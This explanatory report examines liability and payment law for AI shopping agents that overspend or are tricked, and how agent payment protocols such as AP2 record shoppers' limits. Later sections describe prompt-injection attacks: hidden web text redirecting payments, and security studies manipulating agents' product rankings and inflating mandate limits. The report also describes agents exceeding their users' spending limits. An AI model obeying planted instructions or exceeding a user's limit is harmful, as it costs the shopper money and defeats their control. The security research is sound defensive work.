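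UNCITRAL wrote these rules mainly for trade, and Article 8 applies only if the parties have not agreed otherwise. In a consumer sale, any such agreement is usually in the seller's standard terms. According to Busch, a European Commission expert group is working on model contract terms for AI contracting that will draw on the Model Law. *ELI Model Contractual Terms on Automated Contracting in Business Transactions* (Rodríguez de las Heras Ballell and Twigg-Flesner, 2026), a parallel draft, covers only contracts between businesses.

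### An airline and its chatbot

Under Article 10 of the Model Law, a party cannot escape the consequences of breaking a legal rule merely because it used an automated system. Air Canada attempted something similar in the Canadian case *Moffatt v Air Canada* (2024). A passenger whose grandmother had died asked the chatbot on the airline's website about bereavement fares. The chatbot said the passenger could buy a ticket and claim the reduced fare within 90 days. The airline's policy did not allow claims after travel, and it refused to pay.

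The airline argued, in effect, that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions. British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal called this "a remarkable submission". It held the airline responsible for all the information on its website, found negligent misrepresentation and awarded C$650.88 in damages, plus interest and fees. The tribunal handles small claims and its decisions do not bind other courts, but its reasoning fits the tool theory.

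That reasoning does not apply as easily to consumers. The tribunal found that the airline owed its customer a duty of care and had not taken reasonable care to make its chatbot accurate. A household that subscribes to a buying agent can do much less to check it than an airline can to check its chatbot. The decision is more useful to the shopper in case B, because it supports treating the false statements about stock and warranty as the seller's own. It is harder to say whether the seller has deceived anyone if only software received those statements.

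### Europe's acknowledgement rule

Article 8(2) of the EU Consumer Rights Directive requires sellers to ensure that consumers explicitly acknowledge the duty to pay. A seller who breaks this rule cannot hold the consumer to the contract, and British law has the same sanction.

The EU Court of Justice has strictly applied the rule that an order button must make the duty to pay clear. In the *Fuhrmann-2* case, which Wery (2022) describes, a guest reserved rooms at a German hotel through Booking.com and did not turn up. The hotel claimed €2,240 in cancellation fees. The Court held that only the words on the button count in deciding whether the guest had acknowledged a duty to pay, even if the rest of the booking process made that duty clear.

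When an agent clicks a properly labelled button on the shop's website, the seller at least has an acknowledgement on record. If the agent orders through an API, there is no button to label, but the seller must still obtain an explicit acknowledgement from the consumer. If software cannot give that acknowledgement, an API purchase that no human confirms does not bind the consumer, even if the agent stayed within its limit. In case A, an EU shopper could then reject the contract without proving anything about the $200.

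A court might hesitate to go that far. On the tool theory, the agent's acknowledgement is the consumer's own, and a person who links a card and sets a spending limit knows that orders cost money. But the directive requires the acknowledgement at the time of the order, and *Fuhrmann-2* suggests that general awareness is not enough. Busch ranks this among the most urgent gaps in EU consumer law and suggests clarifying that an agent may give the acknowledgement. Until the law is clarified, sellers in Europe take a real risk if they accept fully automatic orders. They can avoid most of it by asking the shopper to confirm, as Shopify's checkout does.

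The acknowledgement rule in Article 8(2) still applies unchanged. On 11 November 2026 the Commission proposed a Digital Fairness Act together with a directive that would simplify the Consumer Rights Directive. The memorandum to the European Commission's *Digital Fairness Act* (2026) describes the changes to the Consumer Rights Directive as targeted amendments that reduce administrative burdens while maintaining consumer protection, which leaves open whether the acknowledgement rule would change. Parliament and the Council have yet to take positions on the package, as EU Internet Law & Policy Blog's *The Digital Fairness Act* (2026) notes.

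### Terms that make every order the customer's own

Retailers can try to settle the matter by contract. In March 2026 the American chain Target changed its terms ahead of an integration with Google's Gemini. Customers must first give an agent explicit permission to use their Target account, which can include signing in, filling a cart and placing or returning orders, according to EMARKETER's *Target limits liability as AI shopping assistants gain traction*. Under the terms quoted by TechSpot, the agent's purchases are then "considered transactions authorized by you".

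The tracking service ConductAtlas reproduces some other clauses. Customers are responsible for reviewing what their agent does and for "promptly notifying" both the agent and Target of any activity they believe is unauthorised. Target "does not purport to guarantee" that an agent will act exactly as the customer intends. Customers can revoke the agent's access at any time.

These clauses leave it unclear what unauthorised activity the customer is supposed to report if every purchase by a permitted agent counts as authorised. Target could answer that the duty covers intruders, or orders placed after the customer revoked the agent's access. A customer whose agent paid $260 would say that it covers that purchase, and American courts often read an ambiguous standard term against the company that wrote it.

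Leaving that ambiguity aside, the terms give Target the stronger argument in case A under either theory. They work much like the agreed procedure in Article 7 of the Model Law. Under the agency analogy, a customer who accepts the terms and links an agent has told the seller directly that the agent may buy. But the terms cannot remove the UETA right to undo an error.

American courts can refuse to enforce an unconscionable term, usually when unfair bargaining has produced a harsh result. Future of Privacy Forum notes doubts about whether agent suppliers' disclaimers that put all responsibility on users would survive this test. Target's clause is probably safer in an ordinary case, because customers choose to link the agent and can disconnect it. They can also return what it buys under the store's standard policy, de Boer reports in *Target Makes Customers Pay When AI Shopping Assistants Make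 Errors*. A court might refuse to enforce the clause for a large order of non-returnable goods that no customer could plausibly have wanted.

If a European retailer copied the clause, the Unfair Contract Terms Directive of 1993 would apply. Under the directive, a standard term does not bind the consumer if, contrary to good faith, it causes a significant imbalance between the parties to the consumer's detriment. The UK's Consumer Rights Act 2015 contains the same test. The Court of Justice applies the directive's test by comparing the term with the law that would govern without it, so the result depends partly on whether the law treats the AI as a tool or as an agent. The clause removes no protection if the law already treats the AI's order as the shopper's. It is much easier to challenge if the law would otherwise free the shopper from a $260 purchase that nobody authorised, because the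 shopper then loses that protection.

The directive's list of suspect terms also includes those that irrevocably bind consumers to conditions they had no real opportunity to learn before the contract. A shopper whose agent accepted the small print unread could cite this, though a right to return the goods means the purchase is not fully irrevocable. No standard term can waive the acknowledgement rule, because the Consumer Rights Directive invalidates contract terms that restrict the rights it grants.

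### Sending the headphones back

In the EU and the UK, a shopper with an unwanted pair of headphones can usually ignore these doctrines. The 14-day right of withdrawal runs from delivery, and nobody has to prove what the limit was or why the agent exceeded it. The seller refunds the price and the standard delivery charge, while the shopper usually pays the return postage. In case A, the overspending then leaves the shopper with a postage bill and some inconvenience, provided they notice it in time.

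EU sellers have had to provide a withdrawal button since 19 June 2026, according to Internet and Technology Law. Busch raises the possibility of a "withdrawal API" for agents that never encounter the button. Consumers can also withdraw without the button by making any clear statement to the seller. A buying agent could be designed to check its purchases against the user's limit and help the user withdraw from any that exceed it.

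The right of withdrawal has exceptions similar to the exclusions from the withdrawal-button rules, which Mondaq lists as including certain hotel bookings and contracts for bespoke or perishable goods. The traveller with a room in the wrong Paris would therefore probably have to rely on the hotel's cancellation policy or the law of mistake. American shoppers are in a similar position for most online purchases.

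## Who bears the loss when the agent spends more than it was allowed?

In case A, the shopper's bank will usually refuse a refund, because payment law protects people from thieves much better than from helpers who exceed their instructions. The shopper's best remedy is often to return the headphones. If a thief hijacks the agent, the shopper has a better claim, though much depends on how the thief hijacked it and how the shopper paid.

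Even if the contract with the seller is valid, the bank's duty to refund depends on whether the shopper authorised the payment.

### American debit cards

The Electronic Fund Transfer Act of 1978 and its implementing rules, Regulation E, cover debit cards, prepaid cards and other electronic payments from a consumer's account. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), a federal agency, publishes the rules with an official commentary. The CFPB's *§ 1005.2 Definitions* defines a transfer as unauthorised if someone other than the consumer initiated it "without actual authority" and the consumer received no benefit from it.

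The federal regulation *§ 1005.6 Liability of consumer for unauthorized transfers* (eCFR) limits a consumer's losses from unauthorised transfers according to how quickly they notify the bank. Someone who does so within two business days of learning that a card is lost or stolen bears at most $50, and someone who takes longer bears at most $500. The consumer's liability is unlimited for transfers made more than 60 days after the bank sent a statement showing the first unauthorised one, if earlier notice would have prevented them.

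Under the CFPB's *Comment for 1005.6 Liability of Consumer for Unauthorized Transfers*, carelessness does not raise these amounts, even if the consumer wrote the PIN on the card. The Consumer Bankers Association, the trade group for American retail banks, notes in *Agentic AI Payments* (2026) that the bank also has to prove that a disputed transfer was authorised.

These protections have an exception that matters a great deal for buying agents. Under the eCFR text, a transfer is not unauthorised if the consumer "furnished" the person who made it with the means of access. The exception ends when the consumer tells the bank that this person may no longer make transfers. The CFPB's *Comment for 1005.2 Definitions* applies this exception to a relative or co-worker who exceeds the authority given, which leaves the consumer "fully liable". A father who lends his daughter a debit card for $200 of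 groceries can't recover anything from the bank if she spends $260.

A shopper who withdraws an agent's permission to spend has to notify the bank. If the shopper only disconnects the agent in the agent's app, they may still be liable for whatever it buys next.

### Is software a "person"?

Regulation E defines a person as a human being or an organisation, and software is neither. The shopper could therefore argue that the exception for a person who was given the card does not apply to an agent. But the definition of an unauthorised transfer also uses the word "person". If the agent is not a person, the bank can say the shopper initiated the payment with software, and a payment the consumer initiated is not unauthorised.

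The bank can also argue that the agent's supplier is the person in question, since it is a company and the shopper gave it access to the account. The Center for Data Innovation, a technology-policy think tank, presumes in *Agentic Commerce Is Coming* (2026) that sharing login credentials with an agent falls within the rule's phrase "card, code, or other means".

Some new products give the shopper another argument. Chargeflow's *Agentic Commerce Regulation in 2026* (2026), by a company that sells chargeback software, describes the ChatGPT Wallet that OpenAI launched on 13 November 2026. The wallet pays with tokens (substitute numbers), so the agent never sees the card details. The shopper could say that they never furnished the agent with anything, though a bank would probably call the token another means of access. The argument would rarely help with this wallet, because users authorise each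 payment themselves with a biometric check such as Face ID.

*New Reg E Liability* (Lande, 2026) suggests that the agent's supplier may have obtained the consumer's card by fraud if it promised that the agent would not exceed its spending limits. Under the CFPB's commentary, a transfer is unauthorised if the person who made it got the means of access by fraud. An ordinary malfunction would not meet that test, but the promise might if the supplier knew the limits did not work.

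The shopper must also have received no benefit, and in case A the shopper received headphones. Courts have counted even quite small benefits under the similar rule for credit cards. The Consumer Bankers Association cites *Citibank v Gifesman*, a 2001 Connecticut case in which a cardholder could not claim unauthorised use because he took $25 a month for letting someone else use his account.

Lawyers disagree about how clear the law is. *Authorizing Agentic Payments* (2026), from Goodwin, a law firm with a large payments practice, calls it "largely settled" that users answer to their bank for any third party, "human or AI", to whom they gave credentials. The bankers' paper calls the exception's application to agents "unclear, at best", and Chargeflow found no CFPB guidance on the question in November 2026. Goodwin is probably right about plain overspending, because the shopper bears the loss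 whether the "person" is the shopper or the supplier. The meaning of "person" matters more when a thief is involved.

### American credit cards

Credit cards fall under the Truth in Lending Act and Regulation Z. Under the CFPB's *§ 1026.12 Special credit card provisions*, use of a card is unauthorised only if the user had no "actual, implied, or apparent authority" and the cardholder received no benefit. The cardholder is liable for at most $50 of unauthorised use.

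This test is harder for the shopper to meet than the debit card test, because apparent authority is enough to defeat the claim, and a working card may create that authority. State law decides whether apparent authority exists, but the CFPB's commentary again makes the cardholder liable when a family member or co-worker overspends.

The bank's investigation will probably support the charge too. The CFPB suggests that issuers compare a disputed purchase with the cardholder's usual spending and check where the goods went. These checks help identify a thief, but an agent that overspends on headphones sends them to the shopper's home.

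Credit cards offer a remedy that does not depend on whether the agent had authority. Goodwin explains that a shopper can dispute a charge for goods that they did not accept or that the seller did not deliver as agreed. The shopper must send notice within 60 days of the first statement showing the charge, and the issuer has at most 90 days to resolve the dispute. Under American sales law, a buyer normally accepts goods only after a reasonable chance to inspect them, so the agent's order is not yet acceptance. A shopper who returns the headphones unopened therefore has a much better case than one who has used them for a month.

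The headphones match the order, so a shopper who is bound by the contract has no right to refuse them. Even if the issuer credits the $260, the seller may then claim damages for breach of contract. Few sellers would sue over one pair of headphones, but a seller might close the customer's account.

Cardholders who first tried to settle a dispute with the seller can also raise against the issuer most claims they have against the seller. The purchase must generally exceed $50 and have taken place in the cardholder's home state or within 100 miles of home. The right covers only the part of the price still unpaid. It does not help the shopper in case A, because the seller did nothing wrong, but it could help in case B, where the seller's agent gave false information.

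### Consent in the European Union

The EU's second Payment Services Directive, from 2015, has no direct equivalent of the American exception. A payment is authorised only if the payer consented to it in the form agreed with the bank. Otherwise, the bank must normally refund it by the end of the next business day. The payer may have to bear up to €50 of the loss if someone misused a lost or stolen card, and all of it if the payer acted fraudulently or with gross negligence.

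Case A then depends on where the $200 limit was recorded. If the bank had agreed to accept the agent's payments only up to a limit set by the shopper, the shopper never consented to the $260 payment and the bank owes a refund. If the limit appears only in the shopper's chat with the agent, the bank can argue that it received consent in the agreed form.

EU law also requires strong customer authentication for most online payments. The bank must check two independent kinds of proof, such as the payer's phone and a fingerprint or password. It must also tie the approval to a specific amount and payee, so a shopper who approved $200 for one shop has not authenticated a payment of $260. Visa secured all the payments in its Agentic Ready programme with passkeys, login credentials stored on the user's device, and linked each payment to the user's explicit instruction.

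To let an agent buy while they are asleep, shoppers can authenticate once and allow a seller to collect later payments, as guests do when they leave a card with a hotel. Under Article 76 of the directive, the payer can reclaim the full payment within eight weeks if the authorisation did not state an exact amount and the sum was more than the payer could reasonably have expected. A shopper who said "up to $200" and paid $260 has a plausible claim. The bank would answer that the agent's order stated $260 exactly and was the shopper's own.

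The European Parliament and the Council reached a provisional agreement in November 2025 on a Payment Services Regulation to replace much of the directive. Its rules apply only after a transition period, so the directive still governs purchases in December 2026. The agreed text gives a refund to customers who pay a fraudster posing as their bank. That would not help in case A, which involved no impersonation.

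### Consent in the United Kingdom

British law kept the directive's consent test in the Payment Services Regulations 2017. Authorisation depends on whether the purchase fell within the customer's consent. A person can let someone else start a payment, so the agent's involvement does not by itself make the payment unauthorised.

The bank must prove that it authenticated the payment properly. Coyle writes that it must generally refund the customer if it skipped a required strong authentication check. She also cites a decision of the Financial Ombudsman Service, which settles disputes between consumers and financial firms. The decision suggests that a customer who gives someone unrestricted use of a card and PIN may have authorised the payments that follow. But the ombudsman often upholds complaints when the pattern of spending points to fraud.

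The Consumer Credit Act 1974 has a test for credit cards that is closer to the American one. Cardholders are not liable for another person's use of the card unless that person acts as their agent or the law treats that person as their agent. If the cardholder willingly handed over the card, the usual cap on liability does not apply.

HM Treasury published a consultation, *Modernising payment services regulation*, in July 2026. Linklaters' *UK to future-proof payment services* reports that the Treasury asked how the rules on consent, authentication and liability should adapt to agents. The consultation closed on 6 October, and the Treasury had not published a response by mid-November.

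### Case A in figures

Rules on unauthorised payments generally treat a payment as a whole. If an agent with a $200 limit makes a $260 payment, the bank will normally refund either the full $260 or nothing, rather than just the extra $60.

| How the shopper paid | Will the bank refund $260? | The shopper's next step |
|---|---|---|
| American debit card | Probably not, because the shopper gave the agent access | Return the headphones if the store allows it |
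| American credit card | Probably not as unauthorised use, but perhaps as goods not accepted | Send the headphones back and dispute the charge if the store refuses a refund |
| EU or UK card, and the shopper approved $260 on a phone | No | Withdraw from the purchase within 14 days |
| EU or UK card, and the shopper never approved the amount | Only if the payment fell outside the agreed consent, or the rule on unexpected amounts applies | Withdraw within 14 days and ask the bank for a refund if that fails |

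A shopper who keeps the $260 headphones has spent $60 more than the limit. One who returns them gets the $260 back, but in the EU and the UK usually pays the return postage. The shopper loses the most, the full $260, if the sale is final and they can't use the item.

Suppose instead that an American bank accepts that the debit payment was unauthorised. Regulation E would let the bank hold the shopper liable for up to $50, so the refund could be as low as $210. Card networks' rules usually remove that liability. The bank would then try to recover the money from the seller, which has already shipped the headphones.

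A spending limit that the bank enforces avoids this dispute. For example, a $260 purchase on a prepaid card holding $200 should fail. British banks can also support variable recurring payments, in which the customer lets another company take varying amounts within set limits. The Treasury proposes a new right of access to support these payments.

### When a thief hijacks the agent

If a thief obtains the card details stored with the agent and spends $260, the payment is unauthorised in all three jurisdictions, because the shopper never gave the thief access. On an American credit card, the shopper should lose nothing, because the CFPB's commentary bars issuers from holding the shopper liable when someone without authority orders online using only the details printed on the card.

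On a debit card, the shopper's loss depends on how quickly they report the theft. If they learn of it on Monday and report it by Wednesday, they can lose at most $50. If they wait until Friday, and the thief takes $260 on Tuesday and another $260 on Thursday, they can lose $310, which is $50 of the first payment and all of the second. They bear the second payment only if the bank shows that earlier notice would have stopped it. The shopper's loss is capped at €50 in the EU and £35 in the UK, unless they were grossly negligent.

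A thief can also trick the agent into paying, without stealing the card details. The usual method is prompt injection, placing text where an agent will read it and mistake it for an instruction. For example, hidden text on a web page could make the agent send $260 to a fake shop.

With a debit card, the bank would say that the shopper gave the agent access and that the agent made the payment. The shopper would reply that the thief initiated the payment, using the agent as a tool, and that nobody had given the thief access. The argument that software is not a person could help the shopper here, because the thief is another person who might have initiated the payment. But the CFPB's commentary on debit cards refers to a person who *obtained* the means of access by fraud, and this thief never had it. If the bank's view prevails, the shopper loses $260.

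The wording for credit cards is wider and fits prompt injection much better, because it includes a transaction by someone who obtained the card by fraud or "otherwise initiated the transaction, through fraud or robbery".

The shopper can often avoid arguing about the agent's authority. A fake shop usually sends nothing, so a credit-card holder can dispute the $260 as goods not delivered, and card networks offer debit-card holders a similar chargeback. But a thief could instead make the agent buy gift cards from a real shop and then take the codes. The shop would have delivered what the agent ordered, so the shopper would have to argue that the agent had no authority to order it.

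In the EU and the UK, the bank may treat a tricked agent's payment as authorised if the agent followed the approval procedure that the shopper and the bank had agreed, even though the shopper consented to buying headphones from a shop and not to paying a thief. The shopper's position is even weaker if they personally approved $260 for what looked like a real shop.

Since October 2024, British banks have had to reimburse most victims of authorised push payment fraud, in which a fraudster tricks someone into sending them a bank transfer. The scheme covers up to £85,000 per claim and lets the bank deduct up to £100. It doesn't cover card payments, so a shopper whose agent paid a fake shop by card would have to rely on a chargeback.

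Even for a bank transfer, it is doubtful that the scheme covers a tricked agent, because it applies when a fraudster deceives a *consumer*. Coyle warns that such losses could be left uncovered, because the payment may count as authorised even though the consumer made no real judgement about it. The shopper could argue that if the agent's consent counts as the consumer's, deceiving the agent should count as deceiving the consumer. That seems fair, but no decision appears to have settled it. On a transfer of £260, the shopper would get at least £160 back if the argument succeeds and possibly nothing if it fails.

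### Why chargebacks fit a wrong purchase badly

When an issuer refunds an unauthorised payment, it often gets the money back from the seller. Davis Wright Tremaine's *The Next AI Frontier* explains that the issuer can pass the loss through the network to the seller's bank, and so to the seller, unless the seller produces enough evidence that the cardholder authorised the payment. Card networks also allow chargebacks on several other grounds, but none describes an agent that ignored its user's limit.

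| Ground for the chargeback | Problem in case A |
|---|---|
| Fraud | The shopper gave the agent permission to shop and pay |
| Wrong amount | The seller charged the $260 that it had quoted |
| Goods not received | The headphones arrived |
| Goods not as described | They match the seller's description, and only the shopper's instruction was different |
| Refund not paid | The shopper must first return the goods or cancel under the seller's terms |

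These categories cover failures by the seller or misuse of the card. In case A, the mistake happened between the shopper and the agent, and the seller may never have seen the instruction. A chargeback would move the loss to a seller that filled the order as placed. A claim against the agent supplier would fit the facts better, but card networks do not decide such claims in their dispute procedures.

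The problem is worse when the shopper set no clear limit. In Goodwin's example, an agent books a connecting flight with one hour to clear customs and recheck the bags. The ticket meets all the traveller's instructions but may be useless. The airline sold a real ticket at the advertised price, so the traveller would have to argue that a usable connection was an unspoken condition of the agent's authority.

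Goodwin expects consumers who merely dislike an agent's choice to present it as a problem with acceptance or delivery so they can get their money back. Sellers with many chargebacks risk penalties or losing their payment processor. Large sellers can use contracts to make agent suppliers cover these losses, but small ones often lack the bargaining power.

### What the card companies promise

Visa, Mastercard and the other major card networks promise, subject to conditions, that cardholders will not have to pay for unauthorised transactions. These promises go further than the law requires, but they don't settle whether a purchase counts as unauthorised when an agent overspends.

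Visa's new rules suggest that the shopper bears the loss. According to Chargeflow, the rules of 24 October 2026 make the cardholder responsible for any actions taken by an "Agentic Payment Provider". They also require the provider to use only the criteria the cardholder set and to keep order confirmations available for at least 120 days. An agent that pays $260 under a $200 limit therefore appears to break Visa's rules, while its user remains responsible for the payment. Visa can disqualify the provider, but the new rules give the shopper no special way to dispute the charge.

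American Express made a more generous promise in April 2026, when it announced Amex Agent Purchase Protection. According to Payments Dive, the program protects eligible customers from "charges related to AI agent error". The terms in *The next generation of commerce* limit the protection to eligible agent errors on US credit cards issued by American Express itself. The agent must be registered with American Express and use its developer kit, and the company must have received the purchase intent that the cardholder authenticated.

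Case A looks like an error this cover should handle. If the agent sent American Express an intent with a $200 limit and then paid $260, the company could see the difference in its own records. A purchase made by an unregistered browser agent that types a stored card number into a shop's checkout would not qualify. In November 2026, Kiplinger's *Who Pays When AI Orders Something You Don't Want?* described American Express as the only credit card provider offering protection against incorrect purchases by AI.

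### What banks and consumer groups want

The Consumer Bankers Association accepts that consumers may have to pay for their agents' mistakes, which could be costly. It also worries about its member banks, because customers will call their bank when an order goes wrong, and one faulty agent could cause thousands of similar disputes at once. Lande, who advises banks, fears that they may unknowingly take on the cost of agents' errors.

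The association thinks new legislation is unlikely soon and may be unnecessary. It suggests that the industry consider private network rules that would apply to developers, sellers and banks. It also warns that agents may choose cheaper ways to pay, such as stablecoins, which are digital tokens tied to a currency. Consumers could then lose card protections without noticing.

In September 2026, a coalition of global banks warned that shopping agents could develop faster than consumer protections and industry standards (Revell, 2026, *Banks warn AI shopping agents could increase risk of scams*). The banks said these agents could expose card details and weaken payment security. The risk is real, but the banks also have an interest in this argument because stricter rules for agents would reduce their own losses.

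The National Consumer Law Center and the Consumer Federation of America took part in the bankers' symposium that led to the January paper. The association kept most comments anonymous, so the paper does not show which proposals the two groups supported. Consumer groups, including the National Consumer Law Center, have long asked Congress to make banks refund payments that fraudsters trick people into making. Such a law could help the victim of a hijacked agent if it treated deceiving the agent as deceiving its user. It would not help in case A, because no fraudster was involved.

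In a proposal closer to case A, the Center for Data Innovation asked the CFPB to update Regulation E so that consumers who use an approved agent keep their right to have errors corrected. The CFPB would then have to decide which agents to approve and whether exceeding a user's limit counts as an error.

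## What do the agent payment protocols prove, and what do they leave out?

Agent payment protocols are shared technical rules for purchases made by software. Some of them record the shopper's spending limit, such as $200, in a mandate that accompanies the order. A mandate can prevent some overspending and later prove what the shopper approved. But it can't show that a seller deceived the agent, and none of the main protocols specifies who pays for a wrong purchase.

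### Placing the order and recognising the agent

OpenAI and the payment company Stripe maintain the Agentic Commerce Protocol (ACP), which is still in beta. ACP's *Documentation* covers checkout and payment. At checkout, the agent opens a session with the seller's system, adds the items and the buyer's details, chooses a delivery option, and completes or cancels the order. The seller creates the order and processes the payment, so it remains the merchant of record, the business that sells the goods, charges the card and handles refunds.

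To pay, the agent obtains a payment token. The example token in ACP's *Delegate payment* works for only one seller and one checkout session, up to a maximum amount and until a set time. These limits protect the shopper if someone steals the token. But the example has no field for the shopper's signature, so if the agent's software requests a token for $260, the shopper's $200 limit has no effect.

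Google introduced the Universal Commerce Protocol (UCP) in January 2026. *Under the Hood* (Handa and Gupta, 2026) describes it as a common language for shopping services, sellers and payment providers. It covers the whole purchase, from finding a product to support after delivery, and Google tells sellers that they remain the seller of record. A UCP checkout can run without the shopper's signed permission. But if the seller and the shopper's platform both support UCP's *AP2 Mandates Extension*, the seller must sign the price and the items, the platform must supply a signed mandate, and neither can go back to an ordinary checkout.

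Visa and Mastercard help shops tell legitimate shopping agents from hostile bots, which can fake the labels that usually identify web traffic, according to Cloudflare's *Securing agentic commerce*. Visa's *Getting started with Trusted Agent Protocol* describes how an agent that Visa has approved signs its request and the shop checks the signature with the agent's public key. The agent also indicates whether it wants to browse or buy and whether the shopper already has an account with the shop, VentureBeat reports. Mastercard's Agent Pay also registers agents and gives them payment tokens, according to a summary by Legal Context Protocol. Under both schemes, the shop sells the goods as before and learns which agent it is dealing with, but an approved agent can still misread an instruction.

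*Verifiable Intent (VI)* (2026), a separate draft that Mastercard developed with Google, covers the shopper's permission. A credential provider vouches for the shopper's device for about a year. The device signs the shopper's limits, and the agent signs each purchase it makes within them.

### AP2 with the shopper present

Google launched the Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) in September 2025. PYMNTS's *Google Unveils a Payment Protocol for AI-Driven Commerce* reported that more than 60 firms supported it, including Mastercard, PayPal and American Express. Version 0.2, from April 2026, has two kinds of mandate. A checkout mandate covers what the shopper is buying and goes to the seller. A payment mandate covers the amount, the payee and the card, and goes to the companies that handle the payment.

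Under AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)*, a "credential provider", such as a digital wallet, releases a payment token for each purchase. The shopper reviews and approves the mandates on a screen called a "trusted surface", which must run on predictable code rather than a language model. The protocol assumes that nobody can reliably prevent prompt injection, so it treats every agent as a potential attacker.

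Suppose the agent finds headphones for $190, including tax and delivery, and the shopper is there to approve the order. The seller signs an offer that lists the item and the price. The agent drafts both mandates from this offer, the trusted surface displays them, and the shopper confirms with a fingerprint. AP2's *Agent Payments Protocol Documentation* defines these fields:

| Mandate | Field | In the headphone order |
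|---|---|---|
| Checkout | Type | Final checkout mandate, version 1 |
| Checkout | Checkout | The seller's signed offer of one pair for $190 |
| Checkout | Checkout hash | A short code computed from that offer |
| Payment | Type | Final payment mandate, version 1 |
| Payment | Transaction ID | The same code |
| Payment | Payee | The shop |
| Payment | Amount | 19,000 US cents |
| Payment | Payment instrument | The shopper's card |

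Both mandates can also carry creation and expiry times, and the payment mandate has optional fields for a payment date and for fraud signals.

The shared code ties the two mandates to one offer. If someone substitutes another product or raises the price after the shopper approves, the code no longer matches and the checks fail. The wallet checks the payment mandate before it releases a token. The seller compares the checkout mandate with its own offer, and its payment processor confirms that the token belongs to this order. The seller and the processor then return signed receipts.

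None of these fields holds the $200 limit. If the agent comes back with a pair for $260 and the shopper approves it in a hurry, every check passes and the record proves that the shopper agreed to $260.

### AP2 with the shopper absent

A shopper who wants the agent to buy later has no final offer to approve yet, so they sign "open" mandates that set conditions. When the agent finds something suitable, it signs the final mandates with its own key.

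| Open mandate | Condition | In the headphone order |
|---|---|---|
| Checkout | Acceptable items | Three headphone models, each with a product ID |
| Checkout | Quantity | One pair |
| Checkout | Allowed merchants | Two named shops |
| Payment | Amount range | At most 20,000 US cents |
| Payment | Allowed payees | The same two shops |
| Payment | Reference | A code that links it to the open checkout mandate |
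| Both | Agent's key | Only this agent can use the mandates |
| Both | Expiry | One hour after signing |

AP2's documentation contains an almost identical example, with a $200 cap for a $199 pair of shoes and mandates that last an hour. The payment mandate can also restrict which card the agent uses and when it pays. For repeat purchases, it can limit how often the agent buys and how much it spends in total.

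The item condition uses product IDs, so to apply it to a request for "wireless headphones", the agent has to turn the request into a list of models before the shopper leaves. If the request is too vague, the seller can ask the shopper to come back and confirm. The agent drafts all these conditions, and AP2 does not require a limit on items, shops or amounts.

When the agent finds a pair for $190, it sends the final mandates with the open ones. The seller checks the item and the shop, and the wallet checks the amount and the payee. If the agent tries to pay $260, the wallet must refuse to release a token.

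The seller does not need to see the $200 cap, because the open payment mandate goes to the wallet, the card network and the payment processor. This protects the shopper's bargaining position, but the shopper could find it harder to rely on the law of mistake if a payment over the cap still goes through.

### Which breaches of the $200 limit AP2 stops

| What happens | Result under AP2 |
|---|---|
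| The signed cap is $200 and the absent shopper's agent tries to pay $260 | The wallet must block it |
| The pair costs $190, but tax and delivery bring the payment to $205 | The wallet must block it, because the cap applies to the whole payment |
| The shopper is present and approves $260 | The payment goes through, and the mandates document the approval |
| The agent writes the cap as $300, the shopper signs it, and the agent pays $260 | The payment goes through, and the record shows a $300 cap |
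| The agent uses one mandate to buy two pairs at $190 each | The agent's own software must prevent it, and the payment companies may reject the second payment but do not have to |
| The agent types a stored card number into an ordinary checkout | AP2 neither blocks nor documents it |

Most purchases by agents probably still happen without AP2 mandates. Aviv, Gandh and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Mandate*, found no complete public deployment to test, so they built their own.

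### Proof, enforcement and loss

A signed mandate proves that someone with the right key approved it. Under AP2, the shopper's own device can sign, using a credential from a bank or another issuer that the seller trusts. The agent supplier can instead sign after getting the shopper's consent on the supplier's own screen, but the seller then has to trust that the supplier really asked. If the shopper later blames the supplier for a wrong purchase, the main evidence will have come from the supplier.

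To enforce a limit, someone has to check payments against it and refuse any that violate it. AP2 gives this job to the wallet and, where one is involved, the card network. A wallet that skips the check breaks the specification, but the specification is not law, so whether the wallet's provider owes the shopper anything depends on its contract and on payment law.

AP2 leaves it to others to decide who bears a loss. Its designers want to give card networks evidence for deciding disputes, but the specification doesn't cover the dispute procedure. Mastercard also excludes disputes from Verifiable Intent. *PACT* (2026), one individual's draft for the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), says that no specification in this family states "who owes whom, and how much, when the work is wrong".

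The card companies' own rules fill the gap differently. Visa's rules make the cardholder responsible for the agent's actions, while American Express covers some errors by registered agents. Two shoppers who signed the same $200 cap could therefore be treated differently for the same agent error, depending on which card they used.

### A valid signature on a bad purchase

Suppose the shopper in case B, whose agent paid $190 after the seller's agent misled it, had signed the open mandates described above. The model was on the list, the shop was one of the two allowed, and the price was below $200. Every check would pass, because the checks only compare the order with the mandates.

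AP2 has no standard condition for quality, warranty or the price at other shops. Mastercard's draft states a similar limit. Software can enforce the amount, the payee and the merchant, but the product's brand, colour and size only provide context.

AP2's designers accept that an attacker may trick an agent into a poor purchase, but argue that the signed conditions keep the worst outcome "strictly bounded". For this shopper, the signed cap of $200 would stop a deceived agent from paying $500, but not from overpaying by $50 in case B or spending $190 on a worthless pair.

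The seller's signature could still help afterwards, because it proves what the seller offered. If the signed offer includes the false warranty, the shopper has strong evidence of a false statement. But AP2 does not prescribe what the offer must contain. If the seller's agent made the claim earlier, while the two agents were talking, the mandates do not record it.

### What security tests have found

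Most published attacks on AP2 target what the agent reads before anyone signs. In *Whispers of Wealth*, Debi and Zhu (2026) built a shopping agent on AP2 and Gemini 2.5 Flash. They manipulated its product ranking in 100% of attempts by planting text for the agent to read. Direct instructions to the agent exposed data from another account in 20% of cases. Newer models may resist such attacks better, but mandates would do little to protect the ranking, because the agent ranks products before the shopper signs for one.

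Aviv and colleagues catalogued 48 threats to version 0.2, rated eight as high risk in at least one type of deployment, and demonstrated all eight on their test system. In one demonstration, a user asks for a camera for at most $50. A dishonest seller's product information suggests that the purchase may need a limit as high as $80, and a faulty update has weakened the agent's check for such changes. The agent drafts a mandate with an $80 limit and no restriction on who receives the money. The user sees no warning and approves it, and the seller charges $80 for the camera.

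All the signatures in that purchase are valid and the wallet works correctly, but the limit it enforces is wrong. The researchers recommend that the trusted surface show the exact limit and reject any limit higher than the one the user stated. This works only if the user's original limit reaches the trusted surface without passing through the agent's language model, which could change it.

Shoppers' protection also depends on how developers set up the agents. *Signing the Transaction but Not the Decision* (2026) reports that AP2's sample program for absent shoppers sets a list of payees and an amount range, while the sample for shoppers who are present leaves these conditions empty. Developers who start from the second sample therefore rely on the shopper to notice a wrong price or seller.

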